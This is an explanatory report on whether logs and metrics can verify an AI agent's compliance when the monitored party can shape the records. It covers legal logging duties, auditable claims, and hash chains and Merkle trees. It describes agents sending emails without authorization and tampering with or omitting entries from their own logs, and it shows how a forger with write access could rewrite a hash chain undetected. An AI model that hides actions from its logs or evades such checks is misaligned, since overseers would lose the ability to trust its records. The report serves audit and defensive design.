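# Can logs and performance metrics verify AI compliance when the monitored party can influence the records?

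## What records exist, who writes them and what the law requires

AI compliance verification means checking whether an AI developer, a company that deploys AI, or an AI system acting for someone has followed a rule. The rule may come from a statute, a contract, a regulator's order or a company's own published policy. The party that must follow the rule is called the monitored party, and the monitor who checks may be an internal team, a paid auditor, a public authority or another AI system. Monitors usually rely on logs and metrics rather than watching the conduct itself. Logs are time-ordered records of events, such as an AI system's actions. Metrics are numbers that summarise behaviour or performance, such as a test score or an incident rate.

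Tax inspectors and financial auditors also rely on records kept by the business they are checking, but AI agents make this problem worse. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools, such as by sending emails, querying databases or making payments. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the agent typically writes the log of its own actions and that, by default, nothing else records each of them. How far a log or metric can verify compliance therefore depends a good deal on which person or system wrote its entries and on who could have changed them afterwards.

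### One agent and one developer

Zhao's teaching example is a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people outside the firm. Suppose a large developer trained the agent's underlying model. A monitor checking both the firm and the developer would receive roughly these records.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Who decides what to hand over | What it cannot show |
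|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log: tool calls, inputs, results | The agent or the software that runs it | The team running the agent; the agent too, if it has write access | The firm | Actions that the agent took but did not log |
| Authorization-server log: permissions granted to the agent | The server, under the firm's identity team | The server's administrators | The identity team | What the approving person understood |
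| Gateway log: emails delivered | The mail gateway, under the IT department | The gateway's administrators | The IT department | Messages that left by another route |
| Evaluation scores | The developer's testers or an evaluator it hires | Whoever holds the raw results | Mostly the developer | Behaviour in a setting unlike the test |
| Incident reports | The developer's or the firm's staff | The same staff, until they file | The reporting company, within its legal duties | Incidents that nobody noticed or recognised |
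| Compute accounts: operations spent on training | The developer, sometimes alongside a data-centre operator | Whoever keeps the accounts | The developer | Work on hardware outside the accounts |

In Zhao's constructed records for 4 March 2026, the three logs record different steps in sending one email. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logs that a named user approved sending a specific attachment to a specific recipient. Three seconds later the agent logs that it is sending the email. At 10:02:15 the gateway logs the delivery, along with a fingerprint of the attachment that it computed itself and that matches the other two entries. Matching entries from three separately run systems are much stronger evidence of approval than the agent's entry alone, which would be weak evidence.

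All three systems belong to the same firm, though. A record is independent if the monitored party neither writes it nor can alter it. Zhao treats the gateway as independent because the audit covers the agent and the team that runs it, and other teams run the gateway. That is sensible for the firm's internal audit department. But if a regulator investigates the whole firm, the firm is the monitored party, and none of the three logs is independent. The regulator would need records from outside the firm, such as those on the email recipient's mail server.

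The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), also divides responsibility for agent logs among several parties. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. Deployers should then configure the logging for their setting and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer has to keep their separate logs consistent. A missing entry may therefore result from an earlier design choice at another company.

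Actual logs fall well short of that list. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tools often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them poorly. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the initial database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell this run from one in which nothing was blocked. Log entries can also lack detail. If an entry records that the agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can determine compliance from the log, however many other events it holds.

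The developer also keeps tool-call logs, incident reports, evaluation scores and compute records. Tool calls are logged as they happen, whereas people write incident reports afterwards and choose what to call the event and where to begin the account. An evaluation score summarizes thousands of test runs in one figure, which means little unless the developer also names the version it tested. Compute records matter because some laws apply only above a certain amount of computation. According to the law firm Cooley, the Illinois statute SB 315 covers models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The developer is the first to count those operations, so its own records can affect whether the statute covers the model.

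### Integrity and completeness

A shop's cash register prints each sale on a numbered paper roll behind a locked panel. If the owner finds the lock intact, the paper uncut and the numbering unbroken at the end of the month, the roll has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the register printed them. A record has completeness if it includes every event that should have gone into it, and the owner cannot establish that by inspecting the roll. A cashier who takes a customer's cash and hands over the goods without ringing up the sale leaves no trace of it on the roll. To check that every sale was recorded, the owner needs evidence from outside the roll, such as a stock count or the customers' receipts.

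Zhao takes from the international auditing standard ISA 315 the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the books contain every event). The register can also fail on occurrence, if the cashier rings up sales that nobody made. Inspecting the lock and the paper would not reveal those false sales either.

The distinction applies almost unchanged to agents. Cryptographic techniques such as hash chains, which tie each log entry to the one before it, address integrity. Vendors often market the result as a "tamper-proof" audit trail. This protection is worth having, and it is rare. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records with any such technique. But these techniques cannot reveal an email that an agent sent and never logged.

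### Four ways of influencing a record

It helps to distinguish four kinds of interference with evidence, because a defence against one often does nothing against the others. Writers on AI oversight tend to call them all "gaming".

Gaming, in the narrow sense, improves the measured number without improving what the number is meant to measure, and every entry in the record can still be true. Zhao's chapter reports an example from CatchBench, a test of methods for spotting agents that hold more privileges than their task needs. On one of the benchmark's six data sources, a rule based only on the order of declarations in an agent's configuration scored a perfect 1.000 because of how the builders had assembled the data. There is no suggestion that anyone exploited this pattern, but a vendor who noticed it could have advertised a perfect score for a detector that cannot identify excess privileges.

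Falsifying a record means putting untrue information in it or removing true entries. Never writing an entry has the same effect on the reader and is usually harder to catch, because there was never an original to compare with. Gaps also have innocent causes. In another part of Zhao's example, the firm loses an hour of its authorization-server log in a storage migration, so no one can match an email from that hour to any approval. A monitor sees the same gap whether a technician was careless or someone removed the hour deliberately.

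Selection means showing the monitor only some of the records, without altering them. A developer might run ten evaluations and publish the best three, or a firm might export logs only from the one department where the agent behaved well. CatchBench illustrates how much selection can change a reported score. Zhao ran a combined set of five detection rules and scored it on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that misses and false alarms both lower. The pooled score was 0.654, but scores on the separate data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601 overall. A seller could truthfully quote 0.961, and a buyer who saw only that figure would be misled about the product.

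The monitored party can also influence the monitor. Collusion is an open or tacit agreement to hide a violation, either between the monitored party and its monitor or among several monitored parties. Capture can happen without anyone agreeing to it or planning it, when a monitor that depends on the monitored party for fees, access, staff or information gradually comes to favour that party's interests. A captured monitor can reach the wrong verdict even if the logs are intact, complete and fully disclosed.

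### Legal duties to log and report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most explicit logging duty among the laws discussed here. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as employment, critical infrastructure or law enforcement, or those that form a safety component of a regulated product. The article thus requires a logging capability, which must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its daily operation. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and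 the people who verified the result. It does not specify who must write the log or whether anyone else must keep a second one. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

Keeping the logs is a separate duty. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's service desk, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the corresponding duty for providers, the companies that put a system on the market. The deployer's duty covers only logs "under their control", which matters when an agent runs on a supplier's servers. Where six months is an appropriate period, a monitor who opens a case in the eighth month may find that the firm has lawfully deleted all the logs. Article 26 also requires deployers who identify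 a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties also cover only high-risk systems, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so the document-emailing agent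 may never qualify.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO, the international standards body, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to the ISO standard and is intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to the German engineering association VDE. VDE's list of the draft's topics includes how to implement logging, how to identify events worth recording and what to put in the instructions for use, but not who should write the log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the ISO text had just reached the final-draft stage and the European draft the enquiry stage. When Zhao checked in September, the ISO text was still at the final-draft stage and the European draft was "under approval".

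The Omnibus addresses dishonest records more than the logging articles do, but only for a limited group of companies. It gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, direct supervision of certain systems, including those that makers of general-purpose models build on their own models. The office may order a company to give access to such a system, explain it and retain any data the office considers necessary. A company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine. This plainly covers falsification, and "incomplete" and "misleading" should also cover much selective reporting. A gamed score that the company reports accurately is harder to fit under any of the three words.

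American state laws focus on reports. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. Under the Illinois law, as Cooley describes it, a developer must notify the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize for the agency, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Illinois law applies from 1 January 2028 and, unlike the other two, also requires a yearly independent audit.

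These incident-reporting duties make the developer responsible for writing the record. In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company with good internal detection has to report sooner after an incident than one that seldom looks for them.

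## State the rule as a claim that records could prove false

Knowing who writes each record helps a monitor only once someone has stated the claim the records are meant to test. An auditor couldn't check "our agent is safe" against any record. "A person approves every external email" is easier to check, but it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers, or whose records would decide a dispute.

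Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records (obtainable from named writers), and the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict. The operator and the auditor agree on all four before either opens a log. Zhao adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an assurance engagement.

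The rule's terms should be defined before anyone checks the records. Otherwise, an operator who finds an unapproved email to a journalist can decide that press contacts were never "external", or that a click in a chat window counted as approval. The operator can select a favorable definition, just as they could select favorable logs, without tampering with any record.

### From a slogan to a claim

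In Zhao's constructed case, the firm whose agent emails documents has a policy called P-7, now in version 3. Every email that leaves the firm with an attachment must be covered by a grant, a permission that the authorization server issues and signs. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

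The auditable version of the slogan is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. The logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway are relevant to this claim. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

This claim is much narrower than the slogan. It leaves out emails without attachments and covers only one month and one version of the policy. A firm could pass an audit of the narrow claim and keep advertising the broad one, so a buyer should ask for the wording that the auditor tested. Someone could also dispute the choice of batch approval. Zhao defends it by arguing that asking a person to approve every action separately may invite automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine and clicking yes. But people can also approve a batch of forty documents without checking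 them, and no log would show it.

A check can only enforce the rule as written. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system with this limit, in which computers on a network detect misbehaviour by other computers. Suppose a shared storage service lets each member declare how much space it will contribute. A detector can expose a member who contributes nothing if the protocol sets a minimum, but not if zero is a valid answer.

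Real records often don't connect an outcome to a rule. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) sampled 25 statements that online platforms had filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires them to give reasons when they restrict content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the count is uncertain, and a stricter reading raised it to 24.

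### Three verdicts

The decision rule for a claim like the March one has three possible verdicts. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that one authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as a grant that nobody issued, the record where the missing item should appear must be complete for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and all of those actions conformed to the policy. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter.

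Nian and colleagues had already used three outcomes (comply, violate, undecidable) to judge single actions. A claim about a whole month is harder to support because it covers every action. If the agent sent fifty-one emails in March, records showing that fifty of them complied do not support the March claim.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) makes the same division using sets, for agents that need to check a user's assumptions before acting. It considers all the states of the world that fit what the observer has seen. The evidence shows a claim to be true if the claim holds in all of those states, shows it to be false if it holds in none, and leaves it open if it holds in only some.

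Zhao works out the evidence for six claims that operators commonly make. The claims in the last two rows below are the most likely to appear in a sales document.

| What the operator claims | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run records, matched to the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
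| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A grant that a user approved through the authorization server, valid at the time and covering the action's details | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records in the two rows above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
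| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and a checkpoint (a short fingerprint of the log that an outsider holds), plus a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" | The evaluated version, scores for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Performance in a new deployment |

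### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao then gives the auditor of the March claim five different sets of evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, even though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. That permission is worryingly broad, but the March claim is undecidable because a configuration doesn't record transmissions.

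In State B, the entries for the 4 March email (tx-19) match across the three logs. That email met P-7. The auditor still has to match every other March delivery the same way before the claim is supported.

On 6 March, in State C, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. Its log entry for the email, tx-23, cites no grant but includes a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface under a user's name. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log contains no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued that grant, this one email contradicts the March claim, regardless of the other records. The user may well have meant to send the document, but the confirmation establishes only that the interface logged a click under that account. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard's warning that such confirmations "do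 not by themselves constitute authorization".

State D is the hour of server log lost in the storage migration. The agent's entry for an email from that hour, tx-31, contains no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other systems' entries. A grant may have existed, so it would be an error to report a violation. The auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

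States C and D can interact. Under P-7, a grant counts if a person approved it before the email went out. If the lost hour had fallen before tx-23, the missing grant might have been in it, and the contradiction would no longer stand. An auditor who finds a gap in the server's log should recheck every verdict that depends on the absence of a grant.

In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, so the agent broke P-7 if it sent that email. If a person sent it, the March claim does not cover it. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke P-7 until another record, such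 as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

Zhao has not tested the method. Researchers could do so by planting known violations among complete records, then deleting fields or whole logs and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that is correct.

### Why identical records leave a claim undecidable

State E suggests that the agent's own log, however well protected, cannot support a claim about everything the agent did. Zhao proves this under four premises:

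- The monitored party, here the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside the monitored party's control and accurately records what passes through it. The monitored party can neither alter nor forge those entries.
- When an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave it.
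- If a record is complete, no event that belongs in it is missing for the period it covers.

A "world" here means any full course of events, together with the records it left, that is consistent with these premises. A decision rule is "sound" if, in every world, it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose that in world 1 the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In world 2 it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees *a* and *b* in both worlds. The verdict depends only on what the auditor reads, so it must be the same in both. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

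More generally, if in every world the monitored party could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported". An auditor who reads only the monitored party's records is always in this position. Adding the gateway's log changes this, because *c* would appear there. But the gateway entry shows only that someone sent *c*, and the auditor also needs the complete grant log to know that nobody had approved it.

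Approvals work the same way. If only the agent's interface recorded the confirmation, there is a twin world with identical records in which no person approved anything. If the server recorded an approval but not the recipient, there is a twin world in which the person approved sending the document to someone else. This is why P-7 requires the grant to name both the recipient and the file.

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not help detect omissions, because leaving out *c* changes none of the entries they protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, warns that anchoring a log with an outsider does not establish that the log captured everything. In one test that Zhao cites, a hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none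 of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

This argument predates AI agents. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov asked which kinds of misbehaviour the honest computers in a network can detect. For misbehaviour that is consistent with everything the honest computers observe, they construct two runs of the network, one in which every computer behaves correctly and one in which the fault occurs. The honest computers see the same messages in both runs, so no detector relying on those messages can accuse a computer in the second run without also accusing it in the first.

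### One exception can contradict the claim

Contradicting the claim takes far less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the records show an action within scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant that covers it. Under Zhao's premises, the action happened without authorization in every world that fits those records. An auditor can therefore correctly return "contradicted" even if the firm has hidden or lost everything else. To return "supported", the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation, by any route the agent could have used. Even those records may not be enough, since the gateway, for instance, must also be impossible to bypass.

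Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on a similar asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one genuine counter-instance refutes a universal law, while no number of confirming instances verifies it. Unlike a law of nature, the March claim covers a finite number of emails, so an auditor could in principle check them all. The auditor would have to know that the list is complete, and a gateway that every email must pass through does more to establish that than any improvement to the agent's own log. Popper also allowed that any observation may be mistaken, so in practice a single conflicting result is not enough to overturn a theory. An exception found in an audit may also be mistaken, which is why it has to be authenticated.

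Whether a rule forbids or requires an action also affects how hard a violation is to prove. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov distinguish faults of commission, where a computer sends messages that no correct computer would send, from faults of omission, where it fails to send a required message. The signed messages prove a fault of commission, but there is "no self-contained proof" of an omission, since the missing message might still arrive. Omissions can also take more messages to detect. If at most f computers are faulty, the honest ones may need 3f + 4 messages for each original message to catch omissions, compared with f + 2 for commissions.

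P-7 requires a grant, so the auditor can prove a breach only by showing that no grant was made, which depends on the server's log being complete. A rule that forbade the agent to email any domain outside a fixed list would be easier to enforce, because a single gateway entry identifying the agent as the sender of such an email would show a breach. Drafters can often choose between the two forms, and a prohibition is usually better where it would serve the purpose.

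### Where the premises fail

The premise that monitored parties never invent entries is the least realistic. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them. Automatic checks of a record's form do little to catch invented entries. Brandes made 164 copies of three synthetic records, each with one planted defect, and ran them through a format validator. The validator rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. A false record that was properly filled in passed every check Brandes defined, including some stricter than the validator.

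The impossibility results still hold without this premise. If the monitored party can cheat in more ways, more worlds fit the same records, and a verdict of "supported" is harder to reach. But the contradiction in State C becomes weaker. In State E, the gateway identifies only an account that people may share with the agent. If the same is true of tx-23, only the agent's own entry ties that email to the agent. If someone could invent that entry, an employee could have leaked the document and blamed the agent. An independent record of which program sent each email would show whether the agent sent this one.

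Records can also be wrong when their writer is independent and honest and nobody has interfered. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements from a company that fingerprints public web pages and checked its own register of 3,413 addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only partially, and 74 of those had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. Each fingerprint was correct for the part that the instrument had read. A mail gateway with a similar limit would log the same fingerprint for two long documents that differed only beyond that limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the writer excluded and why. If a record does not declare its scope, an auditor may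 not use it to draw conclusions beyond what was observed.

People can also compromise a record's independence. In the network that Haeberlen and colleagues studied, a computer that withholds evidence of a violation becomes an accomplice, and the computers that follow the protocol may then be unable to expose the one that broke it. An IT department that exports the gateway log after a call from the agent's team would be in the same position as the accomplice.

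### What a clean record is worth without certainty

Zhao's model also requires certainty, so a sound rule can never be wrong in any world, however far-fetched. Financial auditors do not require certainty, and one could reasonably object that a month of clean logs is some evidence of compliance even if it is not proof.

Sometimes it does. An essay on the website Read the Sequences states the relevant principle: evidence shifts probability towards whichever hypothesis made that evidence more likely. For a clean record, Bayes' rule gives

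P(complied | clean) = P(complied) × P(clean | complied) ÷ [P(complied) × P(clean | complied) + P(violated) × P(clean | violated)].

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a monitor is 80% confident that a firm complied, and the agent's own log comes out clean 95% of the time whether or not it did, because violators omit their violations and the other 5% of logs contain clerical errors. After reading a clean log, the monitor should still be 80% confident, since 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8. A longer log produced the same way would not change that.

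If we add a check that the firm does not control, compliant firms still pass 95% of the time, but only 30% of violators do. A clean result raises the probability that the firm is compliant to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.06), or about 0.93. A failed check changes it much more, lowering it to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.14), or about 0.22. The asymmetry therefore remains, but in a weaker form. A probability of 0.22 is well short of proof, and a monitor who treated every failed check as a violation would accuse some innocent firms.

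The conclusion depends mostly on the 30% figure, which the monitor has to estimate. It could do so by planting violations and counting how many go undetected, but that estimate would probably be too optimistic for a violator who knows how the check works.

A second check helps less than it appears to if it tends to miss the same violators as the first. Suppose each check misses 30% of violators. If their misses are independent, 9% of violators pass both, and two clean results raise the estimate to about 0.98. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for correlated misses. If two checks have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss a violator is p² + ρp(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5, 19.5% of violators pass both checks, and the estimate rises to only about 0.95.

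A clean log can even count slightly against a firm. If 99% of violators' logs are clean because they tidy them carefully, but ordinary clerical errors leave only 95% of honest firms' logs clean, a clean log lowers the estimated probability that a firm complies from 0.80 to 0.79. However, a monitor needs a reason to believe those rates. The Read the Sequences essay criticizes a wartime argument that treated the absence of sabotage as confirmation of a hidden network of saboteurs. An absence of sabotage was more likely if no such network existed.

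### Penalties and whistleblowers

Laws against false records could reduce the share of violators with clean logs, the 95% figure that made the firm's own log worthless. Suppose that fines for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information persuaded a quarter of violators to log honestly. About 71% of violators would then have clean logs, and a clean log would raise the estimated probability of compliance from 0.80 to 0.84. This modest gain depends on violators believing that someone might catch the falsification. If the regulator has no other source, the chance of discovery is negligible, so even a large fine deters few people.

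Penalties can also prevent violations, which raises the starting estimate of compliance. Haeberlen and colleagues expected the existence of an accountable record to reduce some faults through the threat of exclusion or public embarrassment. But if deterrence raised the estimate to 0.9 and violators still hid whatever they did, the clean log would leave it at 0.9.

If the penalty for breaking the rule is larger than the penalty for losing the log, a violator does better by losing the log and getting a verdict of "undecidable". A regulator can remove much of that incentive by making record-keeping a separate duty with its own penalty, so that the lost hour in State D breaches a rule even though the question about the email stays undecided. *PeerReview* describes a harsher arrangement, in which a computer that fails to acknowledge a message becomes "suspected" instead of "exposed", and the others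 stop dealing with it until it acknowledges the message. A contract could similarly suspend an agent's permission to send documents until the firm produced the missing record.

A whistleblower is in effect another independent writer, and sometimes the only one who can report an action that no system logged. Suppose someone comes forward in 10% of real violations and makes a mistaken or malicious report about 1% of compliant firms. Silence then raises the estimated probability of compliance only from 0.80 to 0.81, so it is weak evidence. A report lowers the estimate to about 0.29. If the whistleblower brings a document that the auditor can authenticate, such as the recipient's copy of email *c*, the auditor may be able to return "contradicted". But when an agent sends an email without logging it, there may be no employee who knows about it and could report it.

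## Protect the log against later changes

An agent's own log cannot support a claim about everything the agent did, but a monitor still needs it. The log may contain an entry that contradicts the claim, and the monitor can compare it with the mail gateway's record. It serves neither purpose if someone can change an entry unnoticed before the monitor reads it.

The agent itself may be able to alter its log. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that nine of ten agents, from several vendors, could tamper with their own logs when they had full access to the machine. Tighter permissions stopped some of them but not all.

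Every technique for protecting a log leaves somebody able to cheat. A monitor should ask who can cheat, and whether they have to act before an entry is fixed or can still act afterwards. An entry is fixed once any change to it would leave evidence the monitor can find.

### Access limits and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the agent cannot write. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that does this, with a policy gate and an operating-system sandbox between the agent and the machine. The sandbox mostly worked, but in one of the 66 attacks that tested it, the agent deleted a decoy file outside its permitted area and the system gave no sign of a problem. Even an access limit without such flaws restrains only the agent, so an administrator can still change any entry at any time.

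Write-once storage also restrains the administrator. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it takes a physical medium such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. The administrator can still interfere before an entry reaches the disk, or lose the disk afterwards. Companies also sell "write only" logging appliances, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) observe in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the security of these appliances depends on their working correctly. The buyer has to take that on trust. Cryptographic techniques are meant to make changes detectable rather than prevent them.

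### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature is a value computed from a log entry and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if someone without the secret key has changed the entry. But the firm that runs the agent normally has the key, so it can alter an entry and sign it again, even months later. If the software signs each entry separately, the firm can also delete one without invalidating the signatures on the rest.

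A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, the agent sends four documents and each log entry is just a document's number. Each entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of (previous fingerprint + document number) × 37. The first entry starts from zero, so document 14 gives (0 + 14) × 37 = 518. Document 23 then gives (518 + 23) × 37 = 20,017, which becomes 017.

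| Entry | Document sent | Fingerprint stored at the time | Fingerprint if entry 2 held document 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 518 | 518 |
| 2 | 23 | 017 | 091 |
| 3 | 31 | 776 | 514 |
| 4 | 42 | 266 | 572 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 from 23 to 25 without updating the stored fingerprints. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning gets the fingerprints in the last column, which match the stored ones for entry 1 but not for entries 2, 3 and 4. If the forger corrects entry 2's fingerprint to 091, the auditor can still detect the change at entry 3, because its stored fingerprint, 776, depends on entry 2's old fingerprint, 017.

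But a forger who can write to the whole log can simply carry on, replacing 776 with 514 and 266 with 572. The forged chain is then perfectly valid. An auditor who has only this log cannot distinguish it from an honest log of an agent that sent document 25. The forgery comes to light only if an outsider noted the original final fingerprint, 266, before the change. That note is a checkpoint. (The toy function has a further weakness, since document 1,023 would give the same fingerprint as document 23. Nobody knows how to find such a match for a modern function like SHA-256.)

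Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain without entry 4. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening the work of genome-writing AI agents. It reports that in the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could shorten the log or rewrite it from any point. Adding a secret key to the chain stops someone who can write to the log but lacks the key. To catch the administrator, an outsider has to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. The release can accept such a checkpoint, but its developers do not run a service that stores one.

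The signed and chained log in Zhao's State E has the same weakness. No party outside the firm holds a checkpoint for it, so successful verification cannot rule out a rewritten chain, as Zhao notes. A vendor who offers a "tamper-proof" log should be able to say who holds the checkpoints. If the vendor holds them, the chain protects the log against accidents and changes by junior staff, but not against the vendor rewriting it.

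### Merkle trees

To verify a chain, an auditor needs every entry between two checkpoints, which is slow for a large log and awkward for a confidential one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For the four-entry log, the software hashes each entry separately to get the fingerprints H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, H3 and H4 together to get H34, and H12 and H34 together to get a single root, which serves as the checkpoint.

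Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to know whether entry 2 is in the log. The firm supplies entry 2 together with H1 and H34. The auditor computes H2 from the entry, combines it with H1 to get H12, and combines that with H34. If the result equals the root, the auditor knows that entry 2 is in the log without having seen the other three entries. This is called an inclusion proof. It stays short because its length grows only with the number of times the log has doubled in size. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 kilobytes where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

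A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say the auditor recorded the root, H12, when the log had two entries. After four entries, the firm supplies H34. If H12 and H34 combine to give the new root, the first two entries have not changed. If the firm had switched document 23 to 25 in between, it could not supply a value that reconciled the two roots.

Crosby and Wallach designed their tree for a log operator whom nobody trusts. The operator might keep two logs, each internally valid, and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. The auditors therefore have to compare roots, or the operator has to publish each root where everyone will see the same one. At least one auditor must be honest, and some auditor must check each root. If the operator knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with the entries under that root even after fixing them. The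 operator can also leave an entry out before it is fixed.

Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website security, uses these trees on a large scale. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, so an impostor who obtains one can pose as the real site. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to the tree within a published maximum delay. The certificate may be missing from the tree during that delay, but if the operator misses the deadline, the signed promise is evidence against it.

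The arrangement works partly because the logs are public and each website's owner knows which certificates it asked for, so the owner can spot a false one. An agent's log rarely has a reader like that, because its entries are confidential and outsiders don't know what the agent was supposed to do. The nearest equivalent may be the recipient of an email the agent sent, who can check only the entry for that email.

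### Checkpoints held by an outsider

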